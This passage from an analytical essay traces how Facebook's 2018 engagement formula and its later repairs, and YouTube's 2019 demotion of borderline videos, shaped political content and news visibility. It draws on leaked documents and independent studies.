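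He had a business interest in complaining. BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months, according to the measurement firm Comscore, while ABC News lost 12% and the right-wing site Breitbart lost 46%. But Facebook's data scientists found support for his complaint. A memo that November, "Does Facebook reward outrage?", showed that the more negative comments a post linking to BuzzFeed had, the more clicks the link received. The pattern also held across 13 other popular publishers and domains. The comments may not have caused the clicks, since a controversial story could draw both, but that matters little to a publisher deciding what to write next. The memo warned that some publishers would choose to maximise profit at their audience's expense.

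Political parties described the same pressure. Two Facebook researchers reported in April 2019 that a Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Spanish parties told them they tried to avoid harsh attacks on opponents but ended up using them because they got the most engagement. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

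This gaming was probably more damaging than the padded videos that followed YouTube's switch to watch time. Political parties compete for places in the feed. If one turns to attacks and gains reach, the others lose reach by staying polite, so all of them can end up more negative than any of them wanted to be. Facebook's holdouts could not measure this, just as they did not capture publishers' reactions to the clickbait terms.

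The evidence is weaker than the quotations suggest. The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, and politicians have reason to blame a company for their tone. In June 2018 senior Republicans met Facebook executives with an opposing complaint about the algorithm changes, which Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's former digital strategist, described as a cover for reducing the spread of conservative video. Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* also reports that a former member of Facebook's integrity staff thinks the leaks are easy to misread because the company debates everything in internal posts.

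Posts that provoked anger also did well before 2018. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2017 report that found hyper-political publishers were especially good at provoking it. It also cites a 2019 report that found that, after the MSI change, articles on abortion, religion and guns had risen and the "angry" reaction dominated many pages. According to Platformer, Facebook had weighted emoji reactions at five times a like since it introduced them, about two years before MSI. A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was not a "sea change", because the formula already counted likes, comments and shares.

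Independent research supports the claim that publishers respond to audience engagement, though it doesn't isolate the effect of MSI. *Metrics in action* (Mukerjee, Yang and Peng, 2023) analysed all the Facebook posts published from 2015 to 2019 by major news outlets that Americans use. It found that audience engagement with a topic had a significant overall effect on how much the outlets covered it later. The study period includes years before the 2018 change, so publishers were probably already responding to engagement when MSI introduced new metrics. MSI probably strengthened this existing incentive, but the leaked documents don't show by how much.

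### Political content after 2018

*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) is the best independent attempt to quantify the change. The researchers had 1,115 American users donate lists of the public pages and groups they followed. From a random tenth of those sources, they collected 193 million posts published between January 2012 and July 2023. They used a language model to label each post in English or Spanish as political or not. The model matched the team's own labels on 97% of 500 posts sorted by hand.

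To estimate the effect of the 2018 change, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the trend, the seasonal pattern and some related variables from the period before it. They used the model to project what would have happened without the change, then compared that projection with what pages actually posted. The political share of posts was 15.5% higher than projected in the first year and 22.1% higher over four years. These are relative increases, so if the projected share were 16%, the actual share would be about 18.5% in the first year and 19.5% over the four years. The rise was largest for users aged 18 to 24, at about 41%.

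The estimated change in the number of political posts was less than 1% over every period, so their share rose because there were fewer posts about everything else. A 15.5% increase in their share means that the total number of posts was about 13% below the projection, and the four-year figure implies a shortfall of about 18%. Zaman and colleagues suggest that the update filtered out non-political posts that drew little engagement, but their data cover the posts that pages published, and a ranking change doesn't delete those. It seems likelier that pages about hobbies or local life saw their reach fall and posted less, while political pages, whose posts easily start arguments, had no reason to cut back.

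This is compatible with the leaked documents, because the Polish party changed the tone of its posts, which a count of political posts would not measure. If both sources are right, the formula made political posts angrier and reduced the amount of other material around them.

The study has serious limits, most of which Zaman and colleagues acknowledge. It measures the posts available from pages and groups that people chose to follow, not the posts Facebook put in their feeds. Followed sources made up only 30–40% of feed views in 2021 and 2022, according to the company. The model also assumes that nothing else unusual happened after January 2018, yet the first year included the American midterm elections, and the four-year window included the pandemic, a presidential election and a later attempt by Facebook to reduce political content. The 2018 change could itself have affected the overall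 level of activity, which is one of the model's inputs. The direction of the result is more believable than its exact size.

The timing of another result in the study gives some support to blaming MSI. Facebook had also turned its feed towards friends and family in June 2016. Zaman and colleagues find no significant change in the political share of posts for two years after that update. The share then rises, reaching 9.1% above the projection after four years. The rise begins about six months into the MSI period, so the 2018 update may have caused part of the effect their model attributes to the 2016 one.

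The closest public evidence on what feeds showed is an experiment Facebook ran in 2018, described in Cunningham's *Ranking by engagement* (2023). Some users got a nearly chronological feed that kept the integrity and variety rules. After ten days they were spending 3% less time on Facebook, their MSI was down about 20%, and they were seeing 15% fewer political posts. Ranking was therefore showing people more politics than a mostly chronological order would have. The test compared the full ranking system with something close to no ranking, so it leaves open whether the formula used before 2018 would have shown them less.

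When Hagey and Horwitz published their findings, Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No". He added that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. He is right about that, and nothing in the memos or the 2026 study contradicts him. But the company's researchers had made a narrower claim, which can be true however old the divisions are. They said that the formula rewarded publishers and parties for hostility and that some of them had responded.

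Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering at Facebook, came closer to answering the researchers. He told the Journal that any optimisation gets exploited in some way, and that the company has an integrity team to track down the problems and reduce them. By the end of 2018, within a year of launch, staff had already tracked down much of the problem. They had the user surveys, Peretti's email and the memo on outrage. Data scientists who cited Peretti's complaints wrote that the approach had "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content, such as politics and news", and one of them later called this a growing liability. Facebook later changed the weights, including the one on the "angry" reaction, but in 2020 it still counted that reaction as worth more than a like.

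## How Facebook repaired its formula, 2018 to today

Facebook did not apply its broadest repair of MSI to all users until July 2022. Before then, it changed the formula piece by piece. It cut the points for the "angry" emoji, stopped rewarding some posts for the reshares they might lead to, and switched on dozens of emergency measures around the 2020 American election. In 2021 it began to give less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Most of the emergency measures lasted a few months. In January 2025 Facebook's parent company, Meta, decided to stop limiting political content.

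### The "angry" emoji

Some Facebook staff had worried about counting an emoji reaction as five likes. One asked, "to play devil's advocate", whether it would put more controversial than agreeable posts in News Feed. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news, according to Nieman Lab's summary of a Washington Post investigation.

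Facebook lowered the weight of the "angry" reaction in three steps. In 2018 it cut the weight from 5 points to 4, probably for every emoji, because Metz reports that all the reactions still had the same weight in December 2019. Some time in the following nine months Facebook reduced "angry" to 1.5 points, and according to a post in an employee group on 15 September 2020, the weight was expected to fall to zero around 1 October. In the same round of changes, Facebook stopped counting some "bad interactions", such as deleted comments and comments of a single character.

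Equal weights had also worked less well in some countries than in others. According to an internal note from December 2019, people in Myanmar took a "haha" on a serious post as an insult, yet the formula counted it in the post's favour.

According to a planning document from July 2020, the team's last step included a discussion with communications staff about whether 0 or 0.5 points for "angry" would be "more externally defendable", after which the team proposed 0. Concern for appearances seems to have decided only the choice between 0 and 0.5, because both options were well below 1.5 and the data scientists had already reported the problem in 2019.

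Once "angry" counted for nothing, users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, though Facebook hasn't published the size of these improvements. The fact that users stayed as active as before suggests that Facebook gained nothing by continuing to reward posts for provoking anger for perhaps a year or more after its own data scientists had identified the fault. A trial on a small share of users could have shown this much earlier.

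A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the company continually refines the formula using research and feedback from users. Facebook also came to treat the angry emoji as a warning sign. Its spokeswoman Dani Lever told the Post that the company tries to reduce the spread of content that creates negative experiences, including posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions.

Changing the weight mattered partly because Facebook's other tool, demotion, failed on the most popular posts. When the system judged a post to be bad, it could cut the post's score in half. But the Post found that a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and halving a billion still leaves a score five million times higher than 100. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working", one employee wrote. Removing a fixed fraction of a score helps only when scores are fairly close together, whereas cutting a weight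 prevents some of the enormous scores from building up.

### Reshares and the limit Zuckerberg set

Reshares were probably a bigger fault in the formula than the emoji. If Ben reshares Ana's post and his friend Carla, who has no connection to Ana, sees it, Facebook calls that a "deep reshare". In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of these posts. He wrote that harmful content could go viral "often before we can catch it", and that political operatives and publishers were telling Facebook they relied more on negativity because the formula favoured reshares.

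His colleagues later focused on downstream MSI, the bonus for posts likely to do well further down a chain of reshares. Hagey and Horwitz report that, in early tests, reducing the bonus for civic and health posts helped limit false content. Facebook made the change for both categories in spring 2020, about a year after the proposal on deep reshares.

The integrity team wanted to extend the change to every kind of post. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, proposed this to Zuckerberg in April 2020 and reported his response to her colleagues in a memo. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad", she wrote. He was open to testing, but Facebook would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

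This condition made the repair very hard to approve. MSI counts comments and reshares, and downstream MSI was in the formula to produce more of them. Removing it would tend to lower MSI even if every lost comment were an insult. Zuckerberg's rule therefore meant judging the repair by the same faulty measure it was supposed to fix. Facebook did not face this conflict when it cut the "angry" weight to zero, because users turned out to be just as active without it.

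Zuckerberg had reasons to be cautious. MSI had coincided with gains in daily users and revenue throughout 2018, and reshares also spread appeals for help and local warnings. Facebook's staff took the risk of suppressing these posts seriously enough to track "essential content" when they planned tests of such changes. Hagey and Horwitz don't report how much the wider repair he turned down would have reduced MSI.

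Facebook was more willing to act in countries close to violence. It was already making similar changes in a few places, including Ethiopia and Myanmar, when Stepanov briefed Zuckerberg. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a leaked plan from the company's Societal Violence team, proposed a controlled test of three changes. The plan is undated, but it refers to the civic and health change as already launched. The test would run for a month in most of the countries the team rated as most at risk, leaving out the United States. One change would slow down posts that were moving quickly along a chain of reshares, another would demote posts two or more reshares from the original, and the third would remove the downstream score for shares from the ranking of all content. The tests would cover 3% of users, with another 1% as a control group, and the team would measure inflammatory content and misinformation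 as well as MSI and the number of visits.

The plan also explains why the civic and health repair was weakest in the countries that needed it most. The repair relied on a classifier to identify civic posts, and in many at-risk countries the classifier missed much of the civic content. If 1,000 inflammatory posts were circulating in such a country and the classifier recognised 300 of them as civic, the limited repair would leave the reshare boost on the other 700. Removing the boost from every post would cover all 1,000, but wedding photos and flood warnings would lose the boost too.

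The Societal Violence team called this second kind of change "more defensible" because it alters how posts spread without judging any individual post. When a colleague asked whether the data came only from the United States, someone replied that Facebook had already demoted deep reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and had found that this reduced inflammatory content. The leaked pages describe an experiment that had not yet run, so they contain no results from it.

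Facebook therefore had a repair that its staff believed in and that it would use in a crisis, but it would not apply the repair generally if that materially reduced MSI. This fits the sceptical reading better than the optimistic one. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, put more weight on ignorance, telling the Journal that the platform had grown so complex that the company didn't understand how the emphasis on engagement might backfire.

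### Sixty-three emergency measures

Facebook prepared a much larger set of changes, which it called "break the glass" measures, for the American presidential election of November 2020. The 63 measures were designed to slow the spread of dangerous or violent posts, and the full list is still secret. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) gives the best public description, which covers 12 of them. Its source is a leaked staff memo, which Jackson helped write, from the House of Representatives committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021.

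Several measures used what Facebook called proportional demotion. A classifier estimated the probability p that a post was hate speech or an incitement to violence, and Facebook cut the post's distribution by that percentage:

new distribution = old distribution × (1 − p)

A post that the classifier rated 90% likely to break a rule would lose 90% of its reach, and a post rated at 30% would lose 30%. Internal messages suggest that the method was very effective, but only if Facebook also demoted posts with low ratings, because catching most of the harmful posts required it. If the probabilities are accurate, seven in ten posts rated at 30% break no rule. Executives hesitated to demote so many innocent posts but gradually agreed to.

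Other measures relied on the poster's record. Facebook scored publishers for "news ecosystem quality" and demoted those with low scores, and it reduced the reach of users who repeatedly posted things that fact-checkers had rated false. It also stopped recommending groups less than 21 days old, because its classifier was unreliable at identifying political groups under two weeks old.

Most of the measures Jackson describes didn't last. On 30 November 2020, Facebook stopped demoting posts with keywords about voter fraud, and in early December it ended the proportional demotions. It restored both after the attack on the Capitol, then dropped the voter-fraud demotion again at the end of January. As many as 22 measures were no longer in force at some point after the election, according to an internal spreadsheet described by the Associated Press (in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). In the weeks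 before the attack, groups using the slogan "Stop the Steal" grew quickly. According to an insider's account of the House committee's work in Just Security, Facebook used many of the measures effectively before the election but declined to act decisively as false claims about the result spread through those groups.

A few measures survived. As far as the public knows, the rule on new groups still holds, and the demotion of videos from low-quality publishers was still in place when Meta gave its list to the committee. Facebook again weighed repairs against growth when it dropped other changes to groups, after an internal study found that they reduced the growth of groups too much for the harm they prevented.

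Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, tried to measure the effect from outside the company. They used a Meta dataset that counts how often users saw links to news sites, and sorted more than a thousand news sources by an independent site's ratings for factual reporting. During the emergency period, from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources was around 24% below its earlier level, so a share of 10% would have fallen to about 7.6%. The share then rose again.

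This comparison over time has no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the emergency measures from everything else that happened that winter. Bagchi and colleagues mention that a surge in election misinformation may have inflated the drop. Some of the most important measures were also off for much of December, by Jackson's account, and at least one ended for good in January, yet the lower share of untrustworthy views lasted until March. Other measures on the secret list may have stayed on longer, or part of the drop may have had another cause. The result is good evidence that Facebook's feed can carry substantially less untrustworthy news, but weaker evidence of how much any one measure achieved.

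Bagchi and colleagues criticised an academic experiment from late 2020 that compared Facebook's ranking with a chronological feed, because the emergency measures had altered the ranked feed during the study. The original researchers stand by their process and results. Jackson reports that they told critics they had always presented their findings as more nuanced than Meta suggested. Their paper had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results.

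Some Facebook employees have claimed, in internal documents and in interviews for Horwitz's *Broken Code*, that the company ended the measures in order to protect growth. Bagchi and colleagues suggest that keeping such a feed outside elections might be valuable. A reasonable argument against this is that permanent demotions on 30% suspicion would reduce the reach of many people who had done nothing wrong. But that argument applies much less to the quality scores for publishers, which don't involve guessing about each post, and Facebook withdrew most of those as well.

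### Turning down politics

On 27 January 2021, three weeks after the attack on the Capitol, Zuckerberg told investors that users didn't want "politics and fighting to take over their experience". Facebook had survey evidence for this, and criticism over people's use of the site to organise protests against the election result gave it another reason to reduce political content.

Stepanov and Gupta (2021) announced the first tests that February in *Political Content in Feeds*, a post to which Facebook kept adding dated updates for four years. Facebook started by reducing political content for a small percentage of users in Canada, Brazil, Indonesia and the United States, exempting official health information and government services. On 31 August 2021 it reported that some engagement signals were better than others at indicating what people valued. It would therefore put less emphasis on how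 likely someone was to comment on or share a political post, and more on how likely they were to give it negative feedback.

This was close to what the integrity team had asked for in 2020. Stepanov, who had taken that request to Zuckerberg, was one of the two managers who announced the change. Backstrom told the Journal that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement now outweighed the benefits. In May 2022 Facebook added that people in the tests had reported seeing less content they did not find valuable. It applied the change worldwide on 19 July 2022, more than three and a half years after the memo on whether Facebook rewarded outrage.

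The table uses the invented holiday photo and angry political post to illustrate how much each repair could matter. It starts from their expected points for one viewer under the 2018 formula, including the comments that reshares might bring. It assumes that ranking followed the MSI points, that the classifier recognised the political post as civic, and that nothing else in the formula changed. Facebook has not said how much it cut the weight on comments, so the 5 points in the last row are invented.

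| | Holiday photo | Angry political post |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 | 0.26 | 3.07 |
| Mid-2020: "angry" worth 1.5, no downstream MSI on civic posts | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Late 2020: "angry" worth 0 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| 2022: a long comment on a political post worth 5 | 0.26 | 0.12 |

Most of the fall comes from the reshare term, and the emoji hardly matters for this post. The photo moves ahead only when a long comment on a political post is worth less than 12 points, down from 30. If the classifier fails to recognise the post as political, the post keeps the reshare bonus and the full comment weight, and still scores 3.02 after all the repairs.

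According to a January 2023 Wall Street Journal story excerpted on Election Law Blog, Zuckerberg and Meta's board were tired of accusations of bias and censorship by late 2021 and wanted to go further. From a range of options they chose the most drastic, which was to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible. Views of publishers that Facebook rated as high quality, such as Fox News and CNN, then fell more than views of outlets that users trusted less. Complaints about misinformation rose, and charitable donations through Facebook fell in the first half of 2022. According to Social Media Today's account of the same documents, users disliked the result and engagement didn't increase. An internal assessment called the costs "high and inefficient", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite 'high and inefficient' costs*.

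Meta withdrew the harshest version and kept the reduced weight on comments and shares. Lever defended this approach in a statement to The Washington Times (2023), saying that people had wanted less politics while still being able to engage with it if they chose, and that Meta had tested various approaches before settling on one. This episode is better evidence for the optimists than the reshare decision, because Meta's own measurements showed several kinds of harm and the company changed course within about a year. The signals that led to the change included user complaints as well as activity.

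According to Meta's documents, politics made up less than 3% of views in the feed by then, down from 6% around the 2020 election. Part of that fall would have happened anyway, since political content peaks around elections. In November 2022 Facebook changed the figure in its February 2021 announcement to 3%, which makes it harder for readers of that page to see the fall.

### What happened to the news

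The repair affected much more than angry posts. Facebook had warned in August 2021 that publishers might lose traffic, and Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) estimated the loss in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*. They collected 5.2 million posts that 40 national American news organisations published between January 2016 and 13 February 2025, along with nearly 7.9 billion reactions to them. For comparison, they gathered posts from 21 pages unrelated to news, including Walmart, Netflix and the National Football League. They then used a statistical method to search for dates when the level of reactions to news shifted. The table gives the estimated average number of reactions per post for a typical outlet in the periods between some of those dates.

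| Period | Reactions per news post | Facebook's changes at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 to March 2021 | 2,397 | Emergency measures around the election |
| July 2021 to April 2022 | 1,793 | Less weight on comments and shares, in tests |
| April to October 2022 | 1,185 | Wider tests, then the global change |
| October 2022 to June 2023 | 845 | |
| June 2023 to April 2024 | 520 | Limits on several political posts in a row |
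| April to December 2024 | 633 | |
| December 2024 to February 2025 | 1,193 | Political content returns |

Reactions to news fell by about 78% from the peak to the low point, while reactions to the comparison pages rose. News organisations posted about as often as before, and their websites' total audience stayed relatively stable, so reduced visibility on Facebook is the most likely explanation. Talaga and colleagues find that the drops in 2022 and 2023 were significantly larger for news than for the comparison pages.

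The 78% fall is measured from a year with a pandemic and a presidential election. Measured from the two quieter years before that, when the average was 1,551, the fall is about two-thirds. Reactions are also an imperfect stand-in for views, though Talaga and colleagues checked them against view data where they could. The first significant drop is estimated at 11 April 2022, six weeks before Facebook announced wider tests. Facebook may have widened the tests before the announcement, or something else may have contributed.

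Low-quality outlets lost the most. Over the whole period they averaged 2,924 reactions per post, against 915 for high-quality ones, but the difference nearly disappeared during the years of reduced politics. In the Journal's documents, trusted publishers lost more, but those documents concern views during one drastic experiment, while Talaga and colleagues measured reactions over several years. Outlets that had gained the most from angry comments also had the most to lose once comments counted for less.

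Zaman and colleagues, whose data on followed pages showed a large effect for 2018, find almost none for 2021. The number of political posts fell by 0.4% to 0.6%, and their share of all posts did not change significantly. They conclude that the effect on what users saw was probably negligible, but their data don't support that because they only count what pages published. Talaga and colleagues also find that publishers kept posting at a steady rate, yet they find a collapse in reactions. Zaman and colleagues also date the repair to early 2021, when Facebook was only testing it on a small share of users.

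A successful repair should also have weakened the incentive for parties and publishers to be hostile. Neither study measures tone, so they can't show whether the Polish party that had turned negative ever changed back.

Reducing the reach of political posts can also be unfair to the people who write them. Global Voices' *The Brazilian left's quest to 'tame' Meta* (2026) describes a case that Tom Vandendriessche, a far-right member of the European Parliament, partly won in 2022. A Belgian court ordered Meta to compensate him for restricting his account's visibility in 2021 without enough transparency or a proper way to appeal. The restrictions were penalties for alleged rule breaches, not part of the general reduction of political content, but either kind of demotion is hard for the person affected to detect.

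### The return of political content

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it was changing its approach again. *Our Approach to Political Content*, last updated on 18 September 2025, commits the company to treating politics "more like other types of content". Meta may recommend political posts from accounts that people don't follow on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It says this is because it doesn't want to keep people from posts they may find valuable.

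Mosseri, who had introduced MSI in 2018 and now ran Instagram and Threads, gave two more reasons, quoted by The Washington Times (2025). He wrote that many people had made clear they wanted this content, and that it had "proven impractical to draw a red line" around what counts as political. The second reason is persuasive because a repair that applies only to politics requires a classifier to decide whether a post about school meals or a footballer's protest is political. Facebook had struggled with that question in 2020, when neighbourhood groups suddenly became political.

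His first reason is harder to assess. In 2021 Meta said users wanted less politics, and in 2025 it said they wanted more. Some users surely held each view, and the drastic experiment of 2022 had already shown that muting politics was unpopular. But the first change followed the attack on the Capitol, which had brought criticism on Facebook, and the second came in the month Donald Trump returned to the presidency. Meta ended its American fact-checking programme at the same time, which many people saw as an attempt to appease the new administration, according to *Threats to U.S. lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (AFP, in Japan Today, 2026). Meta has not published survey figures that would show whether users' opinions changed as much as its policy did.

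Since September 2024, Facebook has offered users a setting for political content. At first, people who changed it from the default might see more politics, but by May 2025 they had to change it to see less, according to the updates on Stepanov and Gupta's post. Many people never touch such settings, so reversing the default probably matters more than offering the choice.

Reactions to news nearly doubled, from 633 to 1,193 per post, but only low-quality and medium-quality outlets gained. Talaga and colleagues can't say whether the new policy favoured those outlets or the tense start of Trump's presidency drew people to them. Their data end five weeks after the announcement, and their method dates the upturn to early December, a month before the announcement, though the margin of error includes January. Still, the earlier repair had brought the outlets roughly level, and the lower-quality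 ones began to regain their advantage when Meta withdrew that repair.

Evidence from the following year concerns moderation more than ranking. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, examined nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress. It found that violent threats quadrupled and harassment more than doubled between the six months before Meta relaxed its rules and the six months after. Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct had not increased during 2025, and that it could not address the claims because it had not received the report in advance. Both could be right, because the group counted only comments aimed at politicians, while Meta's figure covers its platforms as a whole. Neither figure separates the effect of looser rules from the effect of showing people more politics.

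As of late 2026, the January 2025 policy is still in effect, along with the user settings. It is not publicly known whether the weights on comments and shares for political posts have returned to their pre-2021 levels, or whether downstream MSI is still off for civic and health posts. The last public weight for the "angry" emoji is zero, from 2020.

Brazil's presidential election in October 2026 showed how little outsiders can establish without that information. Supporters of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva accused Meta of hiding his campaign's posts to help his far-right opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Meta acknowledged that the reach of Lula's profiles had fallen, but blamed "technical issues" and denied favouring Bolsonaro (Teodoro, 2026, *Meta acknowledges the reduced reach of Lula's profiles*). On 19 October, a coalition of Brazilian campaign groups sent Meta a formal notice demanding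 that it recognise technical flaws in its advertising, moderation and AI systems, according to Global Voices. A technical fault is plausible in a system with so many classifiers and weights, but so is a deliberate change. The groups could not check either explanation because Meta publishes neither the weights nor a dated record of changes to them.

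## YouTube's 2019 demotion of borderline content

On 25 January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend less borderline content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules without doing so, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were phony miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and blatantly false accounts of the 9/11 attacks. The videos stayed on the site, but YouTube held them back however well they performed, whereas Facebook's repairs had mostly given certain user actions less weight in ranking. YouTube said the change would apply to less than 1% of content and would begin with a very small set of videos in the United States.

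### Engagement near the line

YouTube presented the change as routine. In its announcement, it compared the change with its campaign against clickbait and with a fix for viewers who had watched one biscuit recipe and then got too many biscuit videos. It did not mention the outside criticism it had received. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the New York Times that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". The Guardian investigated the recommendations that year and reported a senator's warning that "bad actors" could manipulate them. Advertisers had boycotted the site in 2017. An employee who left in 2016 had proposed a similar remedy at least two years before the announcement, and YouTube had turned it down.

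Two months before YouTube acted, Mark Zuckerberg described the underlying problem more openly than YouTube did. In a press call, he said that people tend to engage more with content as it gets closer to what the rules prohibit, and that this seemed to be true "regardless of where we set our policy lines" (Facebook, 2018). According to Packt Hub's summary of the note he published that day, people do this even though they don't like the content. If he was right, engagement near the line is a clear proxy failure, because clicks and comments rise while people's opinion of the content does not.

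It also means stricter rules can't solve the problem. If Facebook banned the most provocative tenth of posts, posts just inside the new line would get the extra attention. Zuckerberg's answer was to reduce the distribution of borderline content, so that people no longer gain from approaching the line.

Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, disagreed, at least about YouTube. He told the New York Times in 2019 that "it is not the case that extreme content drives a higher version of engagement". Neither man published data. The two sites may differ, since a provocative post on Facebook can collect angry comments in seconds, while a video has to hold someone's attention for minutes. But if Mohan was right, it is harder to explain why YouTube recommended so many conspiracy videos.

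### How the demotion works

People outside the company rate sample videos using public guidelines, with up to nine opinions per video. YouTube requires certified experts for some subjects, such as doctors for videos about medical treatments. It then trains machine-learning models on the consensus of these ratings and applies them to hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day, according to its December 2019 progress report, *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*. Videos that the models rate as borderline appear less often on homepages and in the "up next" panel.

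People can still find a demoted video by searching for it or following a link from another site, and YouTube may still recommend it to the channel's subscribers. In terms of the ranking formula, the demotion is a quality signal with an exception for subscribers.

The table uses three invented videos with invented numbers to show how this could change a feed. YouTube doesn't publish the size of the penalty, so the example uses the method of Facebook's emergency measures and cuts a video's score by the probability that it is borderline.

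| | Expected minutes watched | Rated likely to be borderline | Score for a non-subscriber | Score for a subscriber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary on the moon landings | 4 | 1% | 3.96 | 4 |
| "Questions NASA won't answer" | 6 | 20% | 4.8 | 6 |
| "The moon landings were faked" | 9 | 90% | 0.9 | 9 |

Without the penalty, the third video would come first for everybody. With it, non-subscribers see the second video first, because it implies what the third says outright and the models mostly miss it. If evaluators taught the models to rate the second video at 60%, its score would fall to 2.4 and the documentary would come first. A creator who wants recommendations therefore does best by staying just below what the models recognise, and YouTube has to keep retraining the models. Between January and December 2019, it launched more than 30 changes to reduce recommendations of borderline videos.

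Because borderline videos are so rare, even an accurate classifier can demote more harmless videos than borderline ones. Suppose that YouTube checks 100,000 new videos, 500 of which are borderline, with a classifier that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would demote 450 borderline videos and 995 harmless ones. The real error rates are unknown. In *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*, Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2020) point out that creators can't tell whether YouTube has flagged their videos, so they can't challenge the decision. The public also has to trust that YouTube isn't using the same tool against legitimate videos that threaten its business, such as those calling for regulation of social media.

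### The 70% figure

In June 2019 YouTube said that viewing of borderline videos from recommendations had fallen by more than half. On 3 December it reported a 70% average drop in watch time "coming from non-subscribed recommendations in the U.S." According to a footnote, YouTube compared the average for the 28 days from 17 September to 14 October 2019 with the level when it first started to act in January.

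Some press coverage dropped the qualification about subscribers almost at once. The South China Morning Post's *What's happened to those conspiracy theory videos on YouTube?*, a reprinted Washington Post report, said that YouTube had cut the time Americans spent on borderline videos by 70%. The headline of Tubefilter's *YouTube Says Watch-Time On 'Borderline' Content By Non-Subscribers Has Dropped 70%* (2019) was more accurate, but it also covered non-subscribers who arrived by search or from other sites.

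A 70% fall in watch time from recommendations can mean a much smaller fall in total watch time. Suppose Americans had spent 100 hours on borderline videos, 30 of them on recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to. A 70% fall in those 30 hours removes 21, so the total falls by 21%. If only 10 of the 100 hours had come from such recommendations, the total would fall by 7%. It would fall by even less if some viewers subscribed to the channels or searched for the videos instead. YouTube has not published the share of borderline watch time that came from these recommendations.

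The Post's reporters also noted that YouTube didn't give the number of hours behind the percentage, say whether people were clicking on fewer borderline videos, or provide figures for other countries. A spokeswoman declined to add anything. YouTube said that borderline content made up a fraction of 1% of what Americans watched, less than meditation videos. But half a percent of the billion hours that users worldwide were watching each day by 2016 would be five million hours.

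If YouTube counts as borderline only what its own models flag, the comparison leaves out the videos those models miss, both before and after the change, and the statistic improves when creators learn to evade the models. The starting point may also make the improvement look larger, because recommendations of conspiracy videos were unusually common around the time YouTube began to act, according to independent data.

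YouTube later changed the measure. In a fact sheet from about 2021, it set a goal of keeping views of recommended borderline content by non-subscribers below 0.5%, presumably of all views. All borderline viewing in the United States was already under 1% in 2019, so YouTube may have been close to that goal, or past it, before setting it. In February 2022, according to Tubefilter (2022), Mohan said that "significantly below 1%" of views of borderline content came from recommendations, which would mean that recommendations had nearly stopped leading viewers to these videos. If he meant instead that such recommendations produced less than 1% of all viewing, YouTube could have said the same in 2019.

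The demotion also took time to reach people outside the United States. Glenday (2019), in *YouTube tweaks UK referral algorithm to curtail ‘borderline content’*, reported its extension to Britain and other English-speaking markets that August. By December, YouTube was starting to extend it to Brazil, France, Germany, Mexico and Spain. By March 2021, more than two years after the announcement, it covered every market where YouTube operates.

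### What outsiders measured

The best independent check is *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020), which followed more than 1,000 popular news and information channels before and after the change, from October 2018 to February 2020. Every day the researchers took the latest video from each channel and collected the 20 videos that YouTube recommended after it to a viewer with no watch history. They kept the day's 1,000 most recommended videos, which gave them more than eight million recommendations over the whole period. A classifier then estimated how likely each video was to promote a conspiracy theory, using its title, description, transcript and comments. In a test on 340 videos that the researchers had labelled by hand, 78% of the videos it flagged were conspiratorial, and it flagged 86% of all the conspiratorial videos.

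By this measure, conspiracy videos reached almost 10% of recommendations at the end of 2018. That is far more than YouTube's "less than one percent", but YouTube was counting its whole library, while Faddoul and colleagues counted what it recommended after news videos and used a broader definition.

The share began to fall consistently only in April 2019, more than two months after the announcement, and reached 3% at the beginning of June. Faddoul and colleagues therefore accept that YouTube acted, and call its figures mostly consistent with their own. But they also calculated a weighted share, which counts recommendations shown beside popular videos more heavily because more people see them. This share had peaked at about 6%. It was lowest in May 2019 and then rose steadily, and by early 2020 it was only 40% below its level at the time of the announcement.

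They suggest three causes for the rebound. Creators may have worked out how to get around the system, YouTube may have struggled to automate work that people had been doing by hand, or it may have relaxed its criteria because engagement fell or users complained. Ten channels that had supplied more than 20% of the conspiracy recommendations before April 2019 supplied less than 0.5% afterwards. The share from five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from less than 0.5% to 25%.

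Another of YouTube's corrections may explain part of this. Since 2017 the company had been ranking news sources it considers authoritative higher in search results and "watch next" panels, and it names Fox News as one of them. A video about a deep-state plot or alien visitors could therefore be recommended to many people because it came from a channel on such a list. Faddoul and colleagues suspect something similar, writing that these channels seem to enjoy a white-listed status.

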